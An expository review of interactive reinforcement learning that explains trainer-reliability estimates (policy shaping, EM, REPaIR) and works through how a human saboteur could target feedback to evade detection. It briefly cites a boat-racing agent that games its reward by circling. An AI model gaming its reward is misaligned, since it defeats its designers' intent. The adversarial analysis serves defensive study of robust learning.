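# Telling mistaken human trainers from adversarial ones in interactive reinforcement learning

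## Trainers, feedback and the reliability estimate

Interactive reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a person guides a program while it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, using only a numerical reward that a designer builds into the task. The interactive version adds a trainer who watches the program and tells it which of its actions were good, or which action to take next. This guidance may supplement the task's reward or replace it. It is useful because a person already knows things about the world that a program might need millions of attempts to learn. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list dancing robots and dialogue systems among the applications.

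Trainers make mistakes, and some may not be trying to help. Many methods therefore keep a single reliability number for each trainer, the probability that any given judgment from that trainer is correct. Papers in the field usually call this number consistency and write it C. C describes a trainer who makes occasional mistakes much better than one who is right almost everywhere but deliberately wrong in one place, and both trainers can have the same C.

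### A small example

Several papers on the subject use a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A *state* is the board at one moment, described by Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and which pellets remain. The *actions* are moves in the four directions. The *reward* is the score, with 10 points for a pellet, 500 for clearing the board, minus 1 for each step and minus 500 if the ghost catches Pac-Man. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward over the whole game.

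This is hard because an action's consequences can be delayed. A step towards the ghost loses 1 point now and perhaps 500 a few moves later. Q-learning, the standard algorithm in these experiments, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for every action in every state, and at the start those estimates are useless. A trainer who can see the ghost coming can help the learner avoid many deaths.

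The simplest feedback is a judgment of whether the move just made was good or bad. Action advice, such as "go left", comes before the move. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, point out that this timing matters when the trainer is wrong. A robot that follows bad advice has already acted on it, but it can check a judgment against the reward it earned before learning from that judgment. In a comparison, the trainer sees two moves or two stretches of play and picks the better one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparisons are the common form of feedback for language models. Other forms fall in between, such as the relative feedback in *CueLearner* (2025), a multiple-choice hint about how to improve an action. It requires less of the trainer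 than naming the best action and carries more information than a good/bad judgment. The reliability calculation is easiest to follow for good/bad judgments.

### Policy shaping

Many earlier methods turned a trainer's "right" into a bonus added to the task's reward, which meant someone had to choose the size of the bonus. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tried this approach for comparison in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They settled on 100 points in Pac-Man but only 1 point in Frogger, a road-crossing game, where a larger bonus could make the learner loop endlessly. Their own method, policy shaping, instead treats each judgment as evidence about whether the action was the right one in that state, and uses that evidence to change the policy directly.

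Let D be the number of positive judgments minus the number of negative ones that a particular action has received in a particular state. The probability that the action is good is then

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on evidence. It assumes that, before any judgment, the action is as likely to be good as bad. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) states this assumption explicitly. If the action is good, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C. If the action is bad, these probabilities swap. One "right" and one "wrong" therefore cancel, so only the surplus D matters, and each surplus "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C).

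Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 has twice called a move to the left good, so D = 2. The formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.5 it gives 0.5 whatever D is, because the trainer's judgments are no better than chance. With C = 0.2 the same two positive judgments give 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. Because this trainer is usually wrong, a move they call good is probably bad, and the learner in effect inverts the judgment.

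The learner then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from its own experience and rescales them to add up to 1. A learner with no experience yet might give each of the four directions a probability of 0.25. If the trainer judges "left" positively twice, with C = 0.8, and doesn't judge the other moves, the chance of going left rises to about 0.39. Griffith and colleagues also derive a stricter version in which only one action per state can be right. Praise for one move then also lowers the probabilities of the other three, and the chance of going left rises to 0.84.

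All of this depends on a reasonably accurate estimate of C. Griffith and colleagues simulated a trainer with a true C of 0.8 who commented on about half the moves, and gave the learner different assumed values. An assumed C of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while an assumed C of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. They suggest erring slightly on the high side, but warn that an overestimate can leave the learner with a poor policy if feedback is rare. This advice is reasonable for a noisy but well-meaning trainer, but would be risky with anyone else. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) kept the assumed value at 0.8 while the true value fell as low as 0.2, and learners did badly wherever the two differed. Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during learning to future work, which others have since taken up.

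Human trainers did rather well in the first test. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge recorded Pac-Man games, and the researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone. On one board, the learner averaged 462 points with human judgments given under open-ended instructions, 444 with a simulated trainer built from a winning policy, and 426 with no trainer. The simulated trainer was based on one way to win and marked down moves that belonged to others, so its errors were systematic even though nobody had designed it to mislead.

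### One coin for every judgment

Griffith and colleagues assume that the human knows the right answer and that noise corrupts the message on its way to the learner. The formula therefore holds only if errors are independent and equally likely in every state. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many online workers to label items, call this assumption the one-coin model. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) explains the name by describing a worker who flips a single coin to decide whether to answer correctly, whatever the true label is. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* describes the same model as one in which mistakes are independent and have the same probability on every task.

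Griffith and colleagues reason that, if the assumption holds, a learner given enough feedback should end up choosing the optimal action with probability 1 for any C other than 0.5. This can take a long time with a very poor trainer. Over 300 games of Pac-Man, policy shaping scored 0.77 with a flawless trainer commenting on every move, and roughly 0 when C was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no better than learning alone.

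More feedback makes things worse if the trainer's errors recur. Suppose a trainer with an overall C of 0.8 misreads one state and praises the same bad move there ten times. Each judgment multiplies the odds in favour of the move by four, so the learner ends up favouring it by more than a million to one. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a teacher who does not understand the joint limits of a robot arm. The teacher gives sound feedback over most of the workspace but wrong feedback near the limits, favouring short paths that the arm cannot safely follow.

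The one-coin model, which gives each trainer a single fixed reliability, also fits measurements of honest people poorly. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks and asked them to mark when they would take over the controls. Each operator watched each video five times. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, and for one operator 13% differed by more than 100 frames. The variation depended on the operator and on what the robot was doing. The same problem arises in crowdsourcing, where *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021) replaces the single skill level with one that varies by type of task.

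Adding more trainers reduces only some errors. Errors that scatter independently around the right answer average out as ratings accumulate, but errors that lean persistently in one direction remain, even if no rater influences another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider people who rate language-model answers under stress. Their paper offers a hypothesis and no measurements, but the statistical point does not depend on measurements.

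The one-coin model has another gap, which matters for the inverted trainer. Workers' answers alone cannot show whether a set of supposed truths or its exact reverse is correct. If every supposed truth is reversed and every C is replaced by 1 − C, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2, the answers are exactly as probable as before. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ways to resolve this, which are assuming that every worker is at least as good as chance, that workers are so on average, or that one particular worker is. Each assumption is only a weak outside check, because it is about the people under suspicion. If the learner has a trustworthy task reward, comparing the answers with that reward is a better check.

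### Mistaken and adversarial trainers

A trainer is *mistaken* when their false judgments come from noise, inattention or misunderstanding. A trainer is *adversarial* when they choose false judgments for their effect, either to make the learner behave worse or to serve some goal of their own. Neither definition depends on how often the trainer is wrong, so a bored volunteer may be right 55% of the time and a saboteur 99% of the time. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, make a similar distinction by allowing honest workers to be reliable or unreliable.

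Other papers use "adversarial" differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) applies the word to trainers, but the ones it simulates are one-coin trainers, some with a C below 0.5. Trainers below 0.5 err at random, but more than half the time. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) comes closer to the ordinary meaning. Its adversaries may cooperate, and may aim either to lower overall performance or to cause errors on specific data. Its honest workers, however, must behave in a constant way and err independently of one another, so the sincere teacher who misunderstands the robot arm would not count as honest.

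In *targeted corruption*, a trainer gives false feedback in chosen situations and correct feedback elsewhere. This is one of several feedback patterns, some of which can result from either honest mistakes or deliberate choice.

| Kind of trainer | Where the false judgments fall | How they arise | What a single C makes of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Anywhere, with equal probability | Mistaken: slips, a noisy channel | An accurate description |
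| Careless answering | Anywhere, with little regard to the action | Mistaken: haste, boredom | Near 0.5 if the answers are random; a trainer who always presses "good" scores as high as the share of good moves |
| Systematic error | The same kind of situation each time | Mistaken: a misconception or blind spot | An average that hides the bad region |
| Always inverted | Everywhere | Either: swapped buttons or crude sabotage | Near 0, and fully informative once known |
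| Targeted | Situations the trainer has picked | Adversarial | High, if the targets are few |
| Accurate at first, false later | After some point in time | Either: fatigue, or a good record built up for later use | Too high for a while after the change |
| Colluding | The same answers from several trainers | Adversarial: coordination | Possibly high for all of them, if agreement counts as accuracy |

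Systematic error and targeted corruption can produce identical feedback. For example, a trainer who misunderstands how the ghost turns corners may give the same judgments in every state as a trainer who wants Pac-Man caught at corners. In that case, analyzing the judgments alone cannot distinguish the two trainers, but questioning them might.

### Same record, different response

Suppose two trainers have each given 100 judgments in Pac-Man, 95 of them correct, so both have an estimated C of 0.95. The first errs at random. The second is wrong whenever the ghost is in the next square, which happened five times, and right otherwise. The next time the ghost is adjacent, the first trainer will probably be right and the second will certainly be wrong. If either trainer judges a fatal move correct three times, the formula gives odds of 6,859 to 1 that it is. The first trainer would make three such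 errors in a row about once in 8,000 tries, while the second would make them every time.

The sensible remedy also depends on why the trainer is wrong. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that someone who sees a low reliability estimate should inform or replace the trainer, or check whether the task's own reward is at fault. Retraining suits a trainer with a misconception but not a saboteur. Down-weighting, which means lowering C, suits random error. It does little against the trainer who lies about the ghost, because at any C above 0.5 the learner still treats that trainer's praise as evidence in favour of the fatal move. At C = 0.95, one false judgment gives odds of 19 to 1 for that move. At C = 0.6, the trainer needs eight false judgments to exceed those odds, so lowering C causes some delay. Inversion, which means reversing every judgment, works well on a trainer who has swapped the buttons.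 As Yamagata and colleagues observe, someone who is always wrong is as helpful as someone who is always right, once the learner knows it. Applied to the trainer who lies only about the ghost, inversion would correct five judgments but make 95 good ones wrong.

Excluding a saboteur stops their feedback, but excluding honest trainers can do harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the less consistent raters of harmful content reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so they offered no obvious way to screen out inconsistent raters beforehand. It is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better-trained model.

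Unlike random noise, an adversary can also react to the remedy. Once the learner has settled on C = 0.2 and begun to invert the trainer's feedback, a hostile trainer can mislead it by telling the truth, because two honest votes for a good move now leave that move with a probability of 0.06. Barred trainers can return under a new name (whitewashing), and *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) describes workers who avoid detection by giving false answers only on the harder tasks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, try to detect misleading feedback from how a learner's own beliefs shift over time, arguing that momentary signals cannot separate an unpredictable world from a consistent lie. They do not claim that this is enough against a fully adaptive adversary. Erskine and colleagues, whose method estimates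 each trainer's C as it goes, say that any real-world use would require testing against adversarial teachers.

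## Eight simulated trainers whose accuracy is estimated during learning

Policy shaping needs a value of C for each trainer, but in practice nobody knows that value beforehand. At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2021, Yamagata and colleagues presented a way to estimate C while the learner learns. They also extended policy shaping from one trainer to several, and they say the resulting method copes with adversarial trainers. It does cope with trainers who are wrong most of the time, but a trainer who is right almost everywhere and lies in one situation is harder to handle, because the method gives that trainer a high C.

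### How the estimate works

At the start, the learner knows neither C nor the right answers, but it could use the trainer's judgments to work out either one if it knew the other. Given the right answers, for example, it could find C by counting how often the trainer agreed with them. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for this kind of problem, starts with a guess for one unknown, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between the two until the estimates barely change.

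The hidden variable here is whether a given action is the best one in a given state. Suppose a trainer has judged one action in that state, calling it right R times and wrong W times, so that D = R − W. Let p be the probability that the learner's own policy gives to the action, using only what the learner has found out from the task's reward. This p serves as the prior, the probability that the action is best before the trainer's judgments count. The expectation step combines the two:

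P = p·C^D / (p·C^D + (1 − p)·(1 − C)^D)

The maximization step then works out how often the trainer was right, with partial credit for each judgment because the truth is still uncertain:

new C = (P·R + (1 − P)·W) / (R + W)

These formulas come from an earlier version of the method, which *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) applied to wearable sensors. The 2021 version allows only one best action per state, so the first formula also includes judgments of the other actions. Both versions start from C = 0.5.

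Suppose a trainer has praised a move to the left three times and criticized it once, and the learner's policy gives that move a probability of 0.7. At C = 0.5 the judgments don't affect P, so P is 0.7 and the new C is 0.6. C rises to 0.67 and then 0.70 in the next two rounds, and settles at about 0.72. If the policy had given the move a probability of 0.3, the same four judgments would have produced a C of about 0.28.

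A set of supposed truths and its exact reverse can fit the trainers' judgments equally well. The learner's policy resolves this ambiguity because it brings the task's reward into the calculation, through p, as an outside check. Yamagata and colleagues compare each trainer with the learner's policy separately, so trainers do not raise their C by repeating one another's false answers.

This check is only as reliable as what the learner has learned so far. In the 2019 experiment, the "trainers" were two sets of sensors in a home, infrared motion detectors and depth cameras. The learner was a program on a wristband that chose between less and more resource-intensive measurements. The estimated C of both trainers rose during training because the learner came to agree with them, not because the sensors improved.

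An estimate from a single state and action is also very crude. If the trainer has judged the action only once, repeating the two steps pushes the estimate towards 1 when the learner already leans the trainer's way and towards 0 when it leans the other way. Yamagata and colleagues therefore average the estimates into one C per trainer. Each time the learner acts, it moves the trainer's overall C a small distance towards the estimate for the state and action it has just experienced:

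C ← C + α·(C for this state and action − C)

The step size α depends on the new estimate's weight relative to the accumulated weight of older estimates. An estimate's weight is the number of judgments the trainer has given in that state, multiplied by the total size of the learner's Q-values there. Q-values start at zero and grow with experience, so estimates from states where the learner has little experience get little weight. The accumulated weight shrinks by 2% at every update. If all states had equal weight, the average would mostly reflect the last fifty or so moves.

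To combine trainers, the learner applies the policy-shaping formula to each trainer with that trainer's own C and multiplies the results. This is the best way to combine the evidence if the trainers err independently.

### Results in Pac-Man

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on the small Pac-Man game. They first trained a program by Q-learning for 10,000 games, after which it always cleared the board. Eight simulated trainers then compared the learner's moves with this program's choices. The trainers commented on 20% of moves, and each gave the correct verdict with probability C, which ranged in even steps from 0.2 to 0.9 across the eight. They averaged the results over 200 trials of 2,000 games each.

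All eight estimates converged to the true values. The learner improved faster than plain Q-learning, and faster than a learner that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. The formulas show how much that assumption throws away. If each of the eight judges the same move once, their judgments typically favour the truth by about 71 to 1 when the learner uses their true reliabilities. With 0.8 for everyone, the figure is about 3 to 1. (These are geometric means, the natural average for odds that multiply.)

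Yamagata and colleagues also tried the trainers one at a time. A trainer with C = 0.2 helped about as much as one with C = 0.8, and trainers helped more the further their C was from 0.5. When they assumed a fixed C of 0.8 but the true value was much lower, learning suffered severely.

Raykar and Yu point out in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* that EM methods in crowdsourcing, which predate this method, already flip the labels of workers who are reliably wrong. Their own score measures how much information a worker's labels carry. For a worker who is equally accurate on positive and negative items, the score is (2C − 1)², so workers with C of 0.2 and 0.8 both score 0.36 and a guesser scores 0. The general version measures accuracy on positive and negative items separately, so it also gives 0 to a worker who answers "yes" to everything. A single C would overrate that worker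 whenever most of the right answers are "yes".

Erskine and colleagues later replaced EM with variational inference, which keeps a range of plausible values for each C along with their probabilities. Their learner did well at every true C they tried, though it did better when given C in advance. With four trainers whose C values were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the area under the learning curve in Pac-Man rose from 547 without feedback to 632 with it, and to 661 when the learner requested feedback on the moves it was least sure about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the learner chooses insulin doses, this last method raised the share of time that a virtual adult spent in the healthy blood-sugar range from 61% to 89%.

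The method initially assumes that every trainer is about 90% reliable, and it gives this assumption the weight of 100 past judgments. A trainer who is always wrong would have to give more than 80 judgments that the learner recognizes as false before the estimate fell below 0.5. That leniency would be worrying if the learner were choosing insulin doses rather than playing a game.

Three of the eight trainers in the 2021 experiment had a C below 0.5, and these are the adversaries that the method handles. They are wrong at random, without timing their errors or changing their behavior when the learner starts reversing their judgments.

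The honest simulated trainers may also have had blind spots that nobody measured. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained 100 programs to clean a table with a simulated robot arm, then used some of them to advise new learners. The program that scored best at the task itself had stuck to the shortest route and never visited some of the states. A lower-scoring program that had explored both routes made a better trainer. Yamagata and colleagues built all their trainers from one program that had learned in a similar way. Because it always cleared the board, its verdicts must have been sound in the positions it usually met, but they could still have been systematically wrong in positions it rarely met, whatever C the researchers had set.

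### A trainer who lies only near the ghost

Yamagata and colleagues did not test a trainer who lies selectively. The figures that follow are calculated from their formulas and settings, not from an experiment.

The trainer in the earlier example is wrong only when the ghost is in the next square, which happens in 5% of the situations the learner visits. In those situations, the trainer always praises a move that gets Pac-Man caught. Once the learner has learned the game, its estimates of this trainer's accuracy are close to 1 in most places and close to 0 near the ghost, and they average about 0.95. At that average, one false judgment again gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the fatal move.

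If three honest trainers with C = 0.7 all object to the fatal move, their combined odds against it are (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, but the move still leads each alternative by 1.5 to 1.

Even this comparison overstates the honest trainers' influence, because it assumes that all three are right on the same occasion. At C = 0.7 each is wrong 30% of the time, and over many judgments each contributes typical odds of only 1.4 to 1. It would take nine such trainers to outweigh one who lies about the move every time. The eight trainers in the experiment would outweigh the liar, with combined odds of 71 to 1. But if the liar replaced the best of them, whose C is 0.9, the remaining seven would contribute only about 12 to 1, and the liar would outweigh them.

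The lies barely lower C, partly because there are few of them and partly because they occur in states with low weights. Suppose the Q-values add up to 1,000 in a state on the learner's usual route, and the trainer has given 100 judgments there. That state's weight is 100,000. A rarely visited state with Q-values adding up to 50 and two judgments has a weight of 100. If the learner has been on its usual route for a while, one visit to the rare state moves C from 0.95 to about 0.94998. A dangerous state's weight does rise after Pac-Man dies there, because losing 500 points makes the Q-values large, but by then the lie has already caused harm.

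### When experience corrects the lie

The learner's own experience can outweigh the trainer's feedback, and in this game it often does so quickly. The learner chooses moves by the Boltzmann rule, which makes a move exponentially more likely as its Q-value rises. With the settings in the paper, the learner's own odds for one move over another are e^(g/1.5), where g is the gap between their Q-values, so a gap of 4.4 points cancels odds of 19 to 1. The learner loses 500 points when caught and the learning rate is 0.05, so the first death lowers the Q-value of the fatal move by 25 points, which is enough to outweigh even three lies.

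The learner has to find this out separately for every arrangement of the board, because it stores its Q-values in a table and does not generalize between states. A five-by-five grid without walls has 960 states in which the ghost is next to Pac-Man and at least one pellet remains.

Correction takes longer when the harm comes later. Suppose the praised move leads into a dead end where all four moves are fatal. In Q-learning, a move's value depends partly on the best option that follows it, so the dead end looks harmless until Pac-Man has died there after each of the four moves. The table compares the two cases, assuming the safe alternative keeps a Q-value of zero.

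| False judgments at C = 0.95 | Odds for the bad move | Q-value gap needed to cancel them | Deaths needed if the move itself is fatal | Deaths needed if it leads into the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 6,859 to 1 | 13.2 | 1 | 13 |
| 6 | 47 million to 1 | 26.5 | 2 | 18 |

The trainer keeps lying while the agent learns from experience. If the trainer comments on one in every five visits, experience would outweigh the lies in the dead-end case after about eleven deaths. It would take longer if the harm came several moves later than in that case.

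False criticism is more dangerous than false praise, because the learner will try a fatal move that was praised and discover the mistake, but it will stop trying the best move if that move is criticized. At C = 0.95, a single false criticism cuts the chance of choosing the best move from one in four to one in 58, if the learner has no experience of its own in that situation. After three, the chance is about one in 20,600. If the other moves are slow rather than fatal, the learner has no reason to go back to the best one.

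Estimating C makes matters worse in this case. Because the learner never finds out that the move was good, its policy keeps giving the move a low probability. The maximization step therefore counts the criticism as correct and raises the saboteur's C. Task reward is an outside check only on the actions the learner takes, and here the trainer influences that choice.

Erskine and colleagues ask for feedback only where the learner is unsure. This saves the trainers' time and, when they are honest, speeds up learning, but it also collects judgments in the situations where the learner is least able to check them against its own experience.

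### Separate estimates for groups of states

As a remedy, Yamagata and colleagues suggest in their closing paragraph that the learner could estimate C separately for groups of states, which they say might reveal a trainer who becomes unreliable only in certain situations. In the Pac-Man example, one group might contain every state with the ghost in the next square. The trainer's C would be close to 0 in that group and close to 1 elsewhere, so the learner could reverse the lies and keep the good advice.

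If someone has chosen the right groups and the learner knows the right answers, detection takes only a few errors, because a trainer who erred only at random would rarely be wrong three times in a row near the ghost.

Work on honest trainers suggests that the gains could be large. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers, each good at comparing stretches of behaviour in one region of the task and poor at it elsewhere. When the algorithm sent each question to the best-qualified teacher, a simulated walking figure earned an average final reward of 890, against 259 when the algorithm picked teachers at random. For balancing a pole on a cart, the rewards were 756 and 396, with wide variation between runs. But the researchers told the algorithm where each teacher was strong, and they say early attempts to infer this from the answers suggest it is difficult.

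*Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) compares giving each worker one weight for two types of task with giving them a separate weight for each type. In its extreme example, every worker is as likely to be right on one type as wrong on the other, for example 80% correct on one and 20% correct on the other. Separate weights then make the error rate shrink exponentially as workers are added, but no single set of weights does.

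That comparison assumes that the workers' accuracies are known. To estimate them from the answers, Mandal and colleagues have to assume that workers beat chance on average on both types of task, which the workers in the extreme example do not. Their guarantee also requires a number of tasks of each type that grows roughly with the cube of the number of workers. If the types are not labelled in advance, their method for finding them needs each type to make up a fixed share of all the tasks. A very small type is hard to separate from the rest, and a saboteur would naturally choose a small one. The method also sorts tasks by how easy the whole crowd finds them, so one liar among many workers would barely affect the sorting.

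In Pac-Man, grouping states leaves few judgments for the states where the ghost is adjacent. If the ghost is adjacent on 5% of moves and the trainer comments on 20% of moves, only one move in 100 adds a judgment to that group. A finer division leaves fewer judgments per group for every trainer, including the honest ones. If an honest trainer with C = 0.8 in every state gives 100 judgments, the overall estimate of C has a standard error of 0.04, which is good enough for policy shaping. If those judgments are divided into 20 groups of five, the standard error in each group is 0.18. By chance alone, this trainer would be right on two or fewer of the five judgments in about one group out of 20, and the learner would then reverse good advice in that group.

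A model can avoid fixed groups by learning where each person is reliable. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to predict, from the content of each item, how likely each annotator is to label it correctly. The network can use judgments on one item to estimate reliability on similar items, so it does not need a separate stock of judgments for each group. However, it has many more parameters, and the researchers found it much harder to train from scratch. They started it on labels from a simpler method such as majority vote, so annotators are at first rated as more reliable when they agree with the majority. Their simulated adversary, like those of Yamagata and colleagues, gives wrong labels at random, in this case 80% of the time.

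A more modest precaution is to account for the uncertainty in each estimate. Raykar and Yu rank workers by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so that a worker with few labels does not get a high rank by luck. A learner could do the same for each group of states, giving little weight to a trainer who had not yet built up a record there. This would reduce the effect of lies near the ghost, but also of honest warnings in rare and dangerous situations, where the learner has the least experience of its own and most needs a trainer.

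A saboteur who knows the groups can also avoid detection by lying in only a small part of one. If the trainer lies only when the ghost is adjacent and Pac-Man is in a corner, and corners make up a tenth of the group, the trainer's C for that group is still 0.9. Smaller groups would expose this lie, but each would contain still fewer judgments. Even a C near 0 shows only where the trainer is wrong, not whether the errors are deliberate. One of the specialist programs that Cruz and colleagues trained could also have a C near 0 on the route it never learned.

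## A robot that checks feedback against the task's reward

Separate estimates for groups of states only help if someone picks the right groups. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues had already avoided that choice in 2020 with REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), an algorithm that keeps a trust value for every action in every state. It filters the trainer's feedback before it reaches the learner, comparing each judgment with the total reward the learner has earned in attempts that included the judged action, then keeping, discarding or reversing the judgment. In principle, this can expose a trainer who lies in only one situation, but the task reward must be correct, and the learner must have seen enough of the task to judge what a good result looks like.

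### The trust formula

The underlying model adds two functions to ordinary reinforcement learning. F* is correct feedback, which would lead the learner to the best policy for the task's reward R. F is the feedback the trainer actually gives. The model assumes F = Γ(F*), where Γ is a corruption function that may leave feedback unchanged in some states and reverse it in others. REPaIR tries to learn how to undo Γ. The model doesn't include the cause of the corruption, so it represents a trainer's misconception, a badly placed camera and deliberate sabotage in the same way.

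The reward for a single action is a poor check, because the tasks REPaIR is meant for give most of their reward at the end. REPaIR therefore uses the return, the total reward from one complete attempt, or episode. For each state and action, let B be the highest return of any episode in which the learner took that action in that state. If the trainer praised the action, the trust in that praise is

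t = (B − lowest B) / (highest B − lowest B)

where the lowest and highest are taken over all the states and actions seen so far. If the trainer criticized the action, the trust is 1 minus this value. REPaIR keeps a judgment whose trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses one at or below a lower threshold, and ignores anything in between.

Using the best return keeps good actions from being penalized for later mistakes. If a learner makes a sound first move and then ruins the episode, it learns little about that move from the result. But if the same move also appeared in one of the best episodes, it cannot be disastrous in itself.

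In the simulated task, a learner with sixteen objects has to put four in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. It loses 1 point for each placement or removal, gains 100 for finishing correctly, and loses 10 for finishing incorrectly. Starting from empty bins, the best possible return is 94. The worst is about −110, for an episode that runs to the limit of 100 actions.

Suppose the learner has seen both extremes. Praise for a placement that occurred in the best episode gets a trust of 1, and criticism of it gets 0, so REPaIR reverses the criticism. If a trainer instead praises finishing at once, with both bins empty, the best return for that action is −10, so the trust is 100/204, or 0.49. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each learning method. REPaIR keeps this false praise with their thresholds for policy shaping (0.05 and 0.35) but ignores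 it with either of their other two pairs.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two versions of TAMER+RL, which combines the task's reward with a learned model of the trainer's feedback. TAMER-P follows the feedback with probability p and otherwise lets the learner choose. TAMER-W adds weighted feedback to the Q-values when the learner picks an action. The researchers gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of states, and ran 30 trials of 100 episodes at each level. With REPaIR, every method used a fixed trust setting of 0.8. Without REPaIR, they tried ten trust settings per method, from almost complete distrust to almost complete trust.

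The table shows how many of the ten settings REPaIR matched or significantly beat.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 20% | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues counted a level as a success if REPaIR matched or beat more than half of the settings. By this measure, REPaIR succeeded at five of six levels (83.33%) for each version of TAMER and at all levels for policy shaping.

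These percentages make REPaIR look stronger than it is. Five of the ten policy-shaping settings have a C below 0.5, so they treat every judgment as probably false. When all the feedback is correct, almost any sensible method should beat these five. In effect, the percentages compare REPaIR with a user who picks a trust setting without knowing anything about the trainer.

Plain Q-learning, which ignores the trainer, is a more informative baseline. REPaIR with policy shaping or TAMER-W did better than Q-learning when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, and REPaIR with TAMER-P did better when at least 80% did. The researchers report no such advantage at lower levels, including 0%, where the trainer is always wrong and a learner could reverse all the feedback. REPaIR has to learn about each state and action separately, unlike the method of Yamagata and colleagues, which applies one C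 everywhere.

The physical test used a robot arm learning to grasp a cup from above, on a four-by-four grid of positions. The "trainer" was a camera system that gave positive feedback when the arm moved closer to the cup. The gripper hid the cup completely in a quarter of the positions and partly in another eighth, so the camera's errors were systematic. The task reward came from the gripper. If the fingers closed fully, they had missed the cup.

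Policy shaping with REPaIR earned a total reward of 1,788 over 40 episodes, compared with 1,680 with C fixed at 0.8 and 1,027 with C fixed at 0.2. Each condition had only five runs, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The test shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it is weak evidence that the filter improves learning.

### Why the task's reward must be correct

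REPaIR assumes the task's reward is correct and judges the trainer's feedback against it. If the reward is wrong, REPaIR will turn good feedback into bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing program that learned to collect points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. An honest trainer would criticize the circling. But the episodes with the most circling would have the highest returns, so REPaIR would give the criticism a trust near 0 and turn it into praise.

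Everitt and colleagues also prove that a learner cannot find such errors from the rewards alone. Take two worlds in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the first, the reward sensor is accurate. In the second, every true reward is 1 minus its value in the first world, and the sensor reverses it. The learner sees identical readings in both. Whatever it does, its true earnings in the two worlds add up to one point per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. If any kind of corruption is possible, every policy therefore has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. (Regret is the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the truth from the start.)

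Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can fail badly even when only a few states are corrupt, an assumption that would suit a trainer who rarely lies. They construct tasks in which at most two states give false readings and the learner can reach any state and stay there. One learner pursues the highest reading, and another uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true rewards behind the readings. Both can settle permanently in a state with a high reading but almost no true reward. With ten states open to corruption, each learner can lose 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1.

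The proof also limits methods that look for corruption in the learner's own behaviour, such as the one Zhang and colleagues propose in *Learning to Trust Experience*. In their experiments, the learner's trust fell while rewards were corrupt and recovered gradually once the corruption stopped. But the learner computes this trust from its history, so its trust will be the same in any two worlds that give it the same history. The method can therefore work only where corruption disturbs learning in a recognizable way.

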